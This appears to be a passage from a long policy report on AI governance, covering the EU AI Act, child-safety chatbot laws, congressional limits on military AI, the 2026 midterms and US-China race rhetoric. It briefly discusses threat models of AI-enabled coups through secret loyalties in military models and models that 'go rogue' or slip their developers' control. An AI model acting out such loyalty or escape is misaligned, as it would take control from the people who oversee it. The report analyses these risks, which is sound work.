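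The majority's reasoning resembles the coup report's warning about secret loyalties, since both concern a developer shaping a model the army depends on. The warning is sound, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar meant it to apply to company leaders, among others. But here the government used it against a supplier that was trying to keep limits on the government. A security argument for dispersing power can thus help whoever already has the authority to act on it.

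### Limits on military AI in Congress

The dispute led some members of Congress to sponsor the limits. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that by 11 March Senator Adam Schiff was drafting safeguards on both contested uses. On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026)). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand offered a similar bill.

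The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026) argues that some command decisions are too risky and consequential to leave to machines, which presents the bill as a way to reduce risk rather than as protection against a coup. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee took up the annual defense bill, Slotkin expected the base version to include her text and took this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The committee later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. Slotkin's wording may have helped, because her bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft), a phrase already in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*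 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force.

None of this was law by early December. Cooper and Burke (2026) recorded in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. That month, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to put strong limits in the final text.

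Even if they do, the limits will cover only part of the threat the coup report describes. Requiring a human to authorize each use of force won't prevent a coup if that human is staging it. The report recommended that several people share command over military AI, so that no single officer or president could use it against the country. Slotkin's three prohibitions don't require shared command, and they don't restrict the leaders of AI companies.

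## European product rules and child protection: sponsors won without a security frame

While Slotkin's limits on military AI waited in Congress, the European Union already had a binding general law on AI, though it does not cover military AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to protect people's health, safety and rights while keeping a single market for AI products. The Act has been at level 3, a binding rule, since it took effect in August 2024. No defense-adjacent body sponsored it. The same is true of a ban on "nudification" apps, rules on children's use of chatbots, and local votes against data centers.

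### A product law that protects rights

For decades the EU has used a similar procedure to regulate machinery, toys and medical devices. The law sets safety requirements, and the manufacturer must show that its product meets them, sometimes with the help of an independent tester called a notified body. It may then sell the product anywhere in the Union. The AI Act extends this procedure to software. Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must assess the risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

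High-risk systems include AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical scanners, and AI in sensitive areas. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Much of that list reflects fundamental-rights law. A recruitment tool poses no physical danger, but it can discriminate. The Act treats this kind of bias, which the UK institute dropped as a topic, much like a defect in a product.

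The EU's treaties help to explain this approach. They let the EU legislate to keep its market working but leave national security to the member states, so presenting AI mainly as a national security problem would have given the Commission a reason to stay out of it. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, and two years later the Commission proposed a product law that covered many of the same concerns. The Commission seems to have translated these concerns into market terms rather than security terms. This also narrowed the agenda, because the group had wanted AI to benefit society and the environment, and the AI Act leaves most of that to voluntary codes.

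The Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Commission's draft had exempted only military systems, but national governments widened the exemption during negotiations. Strict rules therefore apply to a face recognition system when the police use it, but not when an intelligence agency uses it purely for national security. In Washington, a security label has often brought AI under closer official control, but under the Act it exempts a system from the rules.

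The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The national authorities are largely market regulators, like those that recall unsafe toys. From the same day, chatbots had to tell users they were dealing with AI, and deepfakes had to be labelled.

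The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The British and American governments gave roughly these jobs to security-minded offices, where companies still take part voluntarily. Model testing and the protection of weights therefore reached level 3 in a product law but only level 2 under a security label.

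The comparison isn't perfect. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public security, though alongside public health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the companies that bear the cost are also American, so the rules are easier to support politically in Brussels than they would be in Washington.

### The Digital Omnibus: a delay and a ban

In 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first large group of high-risk duties was due to apply.

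| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Ban on nudification systems | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
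| High-risk AI in already regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus imposed its longest delay, sixteen months, on the part of the Act that draws most on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives an economic justification, presenting the Omnibus as part of a program to simplify regulation and make Europe more competitive. Neither a rights frame nor a security frame gives much protection against an appeal to business. Defenders of the security filter might argue that rules without a security argument are easy to put off, but American officials also loosened the chip controls for commercial reasons while still calling the chips a military danger.

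The same law also banned AI "nudifier" apps. Early in 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, produced nude images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the worldwide outrage that followed. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in March and agreed on one with the member governments in May. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the work, described the apps as a means of "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

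The ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that nobody may sell a system for generating such images, or sell one without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so. The ban also applies to deployers, who put a system to use. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records three new provisions in Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden practices.

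The ban came less than a year after the scandal, whereas the first American chip controls came thirty months after CSET's paper on chips. The ban was an ordinary amendment to a market law, and the people under threat were individuals. Buzan and Wæver thought security claims made on behalf of individuals would struggle to find an audience. One could still call the framing threat-based, since there was direct harm, a notorious culprit and an urgent demand for prohibition.

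### Children and chatbots in American legislatures

American legislators have taken up children's use of chatbots in similar terms. In June 2026 New York's legislature voted unanimously for S 9051, which would ban companies from offering "companion" chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner, to anyone under 18. The state attorney general could fine companies up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's signature, so the vote alone doesn't put it at level 3. California had already reached that level. Since January 2026 its law has required operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

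PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes the states as filling a gap left by Congress. They faced some resistance from the White House. Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. The order also called for a federal law that would override state rules but exempt child safety laws. That exception suggests that child protection is hard to oppose openly.

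Protecting children from AI chatbots has sponsors in both parties in Congress, but Congress has not enacted a new chatbot law. In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes in terms of child safety, privacy and the power of parents. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a package on children's online safety by a large majority on 29 June. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

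Known victims seem to help these bills win sponsors, much as a named adversary helps export controls. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) tells of a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Its main finding, however, is that technology companies were helping to write the state rules and seeking exemptions for some of their key products, so a bill with a popular cause can win a sponsor and still lose much of its content in drafting.

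Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned against "moral panic". Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms to age checks and blanket bans. Critics of securitization similarly complain that fear leads to drastic measures before anyone has checked whether they work.

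### Jobs, bills and children in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026, on the day Democrats won both houses of Congress, 41 local ballots included measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The side opposing development won 40 of them. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Some of the measures were only advisory, but others are binding, such as a ban that Edgewater, Florida, wrote into its charter (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*). Local voters therefore took some proposals to level 3 themselves.

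Their reasons were mostly domestic. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) identifies higher electricity prices as voters' chief worry about data centers, and Mills adds water use and the local environment. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Curi's *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (2026) reports that in Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised to halt construction until the state passed a law on water, electricity, air and property rights. Such measures restrict buildings rather than AI models, so they are only indirectly AI governance proposals.

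Voters also worried about jobs but had much less to vote for on that issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had barely begun. When the moderator asked what policymakers could do, Mamo admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of answers. There is no measure against layoffs as simple as a town refusing permission for a building. On the same panel, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but wanted much broader federal regulation, Mills reports. Accounts of the result paid less attention to child safety than to data centers, perhaps because child safety bills already had sponsors in both parties.

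Analysts dispute how much this changed votes. Mills reports that Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI was the main reason for only 1% of voters. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The two figures are compatible because a voter can have several major reasons but only one main one. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, add that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

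They also disagree about tactics. Curi credits attacks on AI with helping Democrats unseat Republicans in swing districts, while Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) supports part of this explanation, since most Republican voters also opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

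Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day had records favorable to AI. That proves little without knowing how many Republicans with similar records kept their seats. Money may also have mattered, since by Gage's figures, groups critical of the industry spent $44.4 million through AI-focused political committees, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side.

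### How three systems define the problem

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* offers a broader comparison of official language. Its corpus consists of policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, though the paper doesn't say how many documents it used. Software moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. It scored each pair with normalized pointwise mutual information:

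NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

Here P(x) is the share of windows containing term x, and P(x, y) is the share containing both terms. Terms that appear together only as often as chance predicts score 0, and terms that always appear together score 1. If "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows, chance predicts that both will appear in 1%. If both actually appear in 5%, the score is 2.32 ÷ 4.32, or about 0.54.

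The paper then linked the terms into a network for each system. It identified the main concern by counting each term's links, and the machinery of government by using a measure that favors terms with well-connected neighbors.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbors | Conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | Education (0.437), employment (0.401) | Generated content (0.484), labeling (0.460) |
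| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |
| How the paper reads this | AI is a product to certify | AI is a system to make more reliable | AI is infrastructure to keep stable |

The European result comes partly from a single phrase, "health, safety and fundamental rights", which recurs throughout the AI Act. The finding still holds, because that phrase shows the influence of product and rights law. The American result is less certain because "education" and "employment" appear only 16 times each, so a few repeated lists of sectors could have produced their high scores. "Automated system" appears 209 times and "security" 25, which suggests that most of the American texts came from civilian policy. The network is therefore weak evidence of how the NSA or the export control office thinks. In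 Chinese, one word means both safety and security, which explains some of the apparent merging of the two.

The paper also assumes that all three systems have securitized AI. Its European and American evidence looks more like risk management under the Copenhagen School's stricter test.

### Whose filter is it?

The filter has been easiest to find in the executive branches of the American and British governments and in the institutes that advise them. An American president can restrict exports or assign the NSA new work without a vote in Congress, but has fewer such powers over wages or discrimination. Legislators need a majority, and public concern about children or utility bills can help build one as well as security concerns can. The European Commission has broad authority over products but little over national security.

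The division between executives and legislatures has exceptions. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and has nothing to do with rival states. Legislators also describe AI as a threat. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law requiring tests and official approval for the most powerful models. The arguments that persuade the law's last few supporters would be good evidence of whether Congress needs a security case to act.

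The absence of a strong filter in Europe has not helped distributional proposals. The AI Act contains no scheme for sharing the profits of AI, even though its sponsor did not need a military argument. In California, a 5% tax on fortunes above $1 billion was on the ballot the same day American voters rejected data centers. Technology leaders had paid to oppose the tax, and as of the next morning it was heading for defeat, Curi reported. Proposals to share wealth evidently face obstacles that have little to do with security agencies.

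## Adversary framing and trust between states

Presidents and ministers, who also conduct foreign policy, have been the most willing to sponsor security proposals about AI. An argument that names China as an adversary may win over a White House official or a congressional committee, but officials in Beijing can read it too, and it may make them less willing to accept limits on dangerous AI. Scholars disagree about how large this effect is, and much of their evidence comes from the history of other weapons.

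### Sears on great powers and threats to humanity

Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation, whose abstract is reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines why states fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilization. Because no world authority can act for humanity, the great powers decide together whether a warning on humanity's behalf leads to action. They may see the danger as a threat to all of humanity, which calls for restraint, or as a threat to the nation, usually from a rival, which calls for getting ahead. When the national view wins, Sears wrote, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and macrosecuritization fails.

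Sears thought three conditions influence which account wins: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength and goals of the domestic groups on each side, and leaders' beliefs about the threat.

He studied three cases in detail. In the first, the United States proposed in 1946 that an international body control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb until the Americans gave up theirs, the Americans wanted controls first, and the plan failed. In the second, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the two rivals agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. The third is AI since 2014. He also compared several other dangers more briefly. The table lists his verdicts alongside facts that complicate them.

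| Danger | Did the great powers agree to treat it as a threat to humanity? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy in the 1940s | No | Leaders disagreed about how dangerous it was |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | The great powers kept their own |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear winter | Yes | Large arsenals remain |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Industry found substitutes for the chemicals |
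| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | Nuclear states think deterrence protects them |
| Climate change and biodiversity loss | No | Action is expensive with or without a rival |
| AI | No | The outcome is still open |

Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, an appreciation by a colleague at Cambridge, asks whether Sears should have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, since the Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history. Belfield also suggests that Sears could have counted the superpowers' limits on missile defenses as a success.

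With so few cases, reclassifying one or two would change the pattern. The effect of framing is also hard to separate from that of rivalry. Two governments that already distrust each other will probably both describe a new weapon in national terms and refuse to share control of it. If that is what happened to the 1946 plan, different framing would not have saved it. The biological weapons case shows that rivals can agree, but generals with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones, so they gave up less than they would have in 1946.

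Other scholars give the adversary a smaller part in explaining the same failures. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist who builds on Sears's work, points out that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall argues that by the time people agreed on the danger, armies and alliances had organized themselves around the bomb. Each generation also enjoys the benefits of deterrence and leaves most of the risk to later ones. In surveys, many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizable chance of killing them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. People can neglect a danger to humanity without anyone stirring up fear of a rival. In a related study of nuclear weapons and climate change, *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization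 of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such threats.

Speaking for humanity also has dangers. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. As an example of where this can lead, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building a civilization-ending technology. They doubt that people using a vocabulary developed for defending states will drop the habits that come with it when they apply it to defending the whole species.

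### Aschenbrenner and his critics

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that makes one of the most forceful arguments for national framing. It predicts that AI will soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and that the first country to build such AI will gain a decisive military advantage. It concludes that the United States must win, with its government eventually running the work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay as threat-based securitization at the national level, in which the United States represents a "free world" that needs protecting and China is the main threat.

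Aschenbrenner also argued for a large American lead on safety grounds. A lead of a year or two would let the United States spend six months of it on alignment research at the most dangerous moment, which a lead of a month or two would not allow. The longer lead would also let it negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Within weeks, a critic on the online forums where AI safety researchers debate used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three described the race with China and only one clearly meant a danger to everyone. The critic's larger complaint was that Aschenbrenner presented a race as inevitable while helping to bring it about.

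The critic also doubted that the United States would ever give up any of its lead for safety. Officials who believe that national survival depends on being ahead find it hard to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. So the fear that drives the United States to build a lead would have to fade before anyone could give up some of that lead for safety.

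One reader, persuaded by the essay and "a little chastened", identified what may be the real disagreement: Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve alignment in a matter of months, given the time, and many of his opponents don't. Another agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored alternatives but still thought him more likely to be right about the best course. A third objected to the critic's claim that national framing is dangerous "definitionally". Sears had defined macrosecuritization failure to include failing to reduce the danger, but whether national framing causes such failure is a question of fact. The critic conceded that the wording was poor. The third reader also thought political opposition left working with national security officials as the only realistic option. The critic answered that the officials' record was so bad that almost any other route was preferable, but had little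 to offer a reader who expected both a pause and a global agreement to fail.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise further objections to Aschenbrenner's argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He has to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it with tolerable losses. He rightly fears permanent totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home, the subject of the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. He also assumes that the winner would care about safety, but they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

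The length of the American lead also matters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, put it about six months behind American models in general abilities. That lead is longer than Aschenbrenner's worst case but well short of the year or two he wanted.

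### When trust decides the outcome

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts Aschenbrenner's premises but rejects his conclusion. If governments know that superintelligence would overturn the military balance, the country that is behind has a reason to attack before its rival finishes building it. Secrecy would offer limited protection, because spies can exploit people who are careless, bribable or ideologically sympathetic. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

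In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the country's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p > p + 2, or when p is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 70% holds back. If a hostile speech lowers its estimate to 60%, it races, even though its preferences have not changed.

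If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 3p + 2. That is more than 4p for every possible p, so the country races however much it trusts its rival. Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment raises the value of winning by making it look safe, while expecting the winner to lose control of its own AI lowers it. The argument about rhetoric therefore depends partly on whether the winner could control its AI, a technical question that diplomats can't settle.

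### Race rhetoric since 2018

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of having one. An actual race gives competitors a reason to neglect safety and raises the chance of conflict. Talk of a race can encourage the same neglect and make it harder for countries to discuss shared problems, even if no government is yet racing.

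Much of the later writing is about whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written for Transformer by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main plan for applying AI across its economy does not mention artificial general intelligence. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it is pursuing general intelligence, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

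Restraint in official documents is limited evidence, since a government with a secret program would probably not announce it. Several Chinese companies do say they want to build general intelligence, and their models are only months behind. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also note that the US government has allowed sales of powerful chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would not do.

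American companies began using the story of a race with China early on. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America who dislikes this practice, called it an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it through. Biden's officials used the word to restrict chip sales, while Trump's advisers used it to argue for the opposite policy of selling American technology as widely as possible.

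Transformer discloses its stake in this history. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also given grants to CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the institutions that shaped Biden's approach.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the narrative comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI's military uses as central to national security. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) traces anti-Chinese racial ideas in the narrative, which would make it offensive in China as well as alarming. The Wire China observes that Trump's administration seems more skeptical of general intelligence than Biden's was, yet still describes the contest with China as zero-sum. Cambridge researchers challenged that description in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public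 Policy.

The most direct evidence that adversary framing does harm is a remark a Chinese participant made to Sacks at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. During the conference, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The effect is plausible, because opponents of regulation in Washington similarly point to China to support their case. But this is a single remark, relayed by Sacks, an American critic of the race narrative.

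No study in this literature measures trust. Sears compared historical outcomes, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded American texts, and Transformer drew on interviews and public documents. Those methods can establish what people said and did, but not how far Chinese officials' confidence in American promises fell, or whether speeches lowered it more than the chip controls did. Asking Chinese experts to judge the same proposal with and without the hostile language would come closer to measuring trust, though experts may not answer as ministers would.

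### National measures that protect other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the best case that national framing need not be harmful. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but foreigners would be safer too. Similarly, the United States may want to keep model weights from China, but the same security measures also keep them from criminals and terrorists who could attack anyone.

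In their view, the effect of securitization depends less on whose safety a government invokes than on how it describes the threat and responds to it. If officials fear the technology itself, many of their precautions will help other states, and governments that share the fear may later cooperate. If they mainly fear losing to a rival, they are more likely to build weapons, hurry, and resist agreements. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones (2025) likewise treats national and human survival as intertwined, since no nation survives the collapse of civilization.

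Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think national action can come first because a government can start its own bureaucracy more easily than a treaty. They cite biological weapons, which they say states gave up for national reasons before negotiating the convention. The dates only partly support this. Britain had ended its offensive program in the 1950s and proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. President Nixon renounced the American program in November 1969, after Britain had put forward a draft treaty, so his decision helped a negotiation already under way.

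The convention had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing, which also limits the lesson. The American renunciation did benefit other countries by reducing the number of places from which such weapons could spread, but it gave the United States no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union had done the same.

Two American AI measures of 2026 had a national security justification but affected other countries differently. Voluntary help with securing data centers protects everyone from a thief who would misuse a model. The June order on Mythos and Fable cut off allied countries that wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in their own software.

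### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

The United States and China continued to cooperate on AI after the US chip controls of October 2022, which suggests that adversary framing does not destroy cooperation quickly. In November 2023 both countries joined Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which said that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the General Assembly on helping poorer countries develop AI. In November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

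None of these texts required anyone to slow down or submit to inspection, so the two governments could sign them without much trust. They are still evidence against a simple version of Sears's argument, in which a national account displaces the global one, because Washington used both for about two years.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was a sharper break. China, which the Americans described as the adversary, signed the closing declaration, though it required little of China. The United States and Britain refused to sign. In a speech quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Vice President Vance accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for military and surveillance purposes. But he spent much of the speech attacking "excessive regulation", and Europeans were the obvious target. Britain complained that the declaration contained too little about national security.

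The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. It did not include China, so from the start it consisted mainly of American partners. The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network did the same in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Scientific measurement was easier for the Trump administration to support than safety. The two institutes also kept working together, as shown by their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A shared concern about Chinese models may have strengthened trust among allies, an effect often overlooked in accounts of the race narrative.

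Rendall and colleagues favor joint safety research by the United States and China. Even if AI arms control fails, they argue, joint research would make it more likely that whoever first builds superintelligence knows how to align it. This requires less trust than a treaty, but some safety research also makes models more capable, so each side would worry about helping the other.

The United States has opposed AI governance at the United Nations for reasons beyond rivalry with China. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI, which has no power over companies. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Hostility to international organizations explains that vote better than fear of China, although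 the two can reinforce each other.

Direct talks remained possible despite adversary framing. In 2026 Transformer relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Shortly before, Bessent had written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. His remark was part of a conservative backlash against Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Politicians can evidently use adversary language for a domestic audience while preparing to negotiate, and the other side may discount some of that language.

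### China's draft controls and the calls to slow down

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

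China restricted exports of some AI technology in 2020, two years before the main American chip controls, so the practice did not begin as a reply to them. The draft is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, or that American controls taught China to treat AI as a strategic asset, although it resembles the American Diffusion Rule, which also exempted published models. Despite the ministry's stated purpose, the draft is also not a clear case of a national measure that protects everyone, because it would exempt models that anyone can already download and therefore misuse.

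The calls to slow AI development test Aschenbrenner's argument more directly, because the leading country would have to give up some of its lead. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

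Amodei gave the details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He has long been one of the most prominent supporters of chip controls, and has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. He evidently considers fear of China compatible with a slower pace of AI development.

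The administration has been less receptive. In September Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues list his administration among the critics of regulation who cite the danger of falling behind. Aschenbrenner's critic had predicted roughly this response from a government with a lead. But Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". That complaint, that large companies write rules to suit themselves, would apply even without competition from China.

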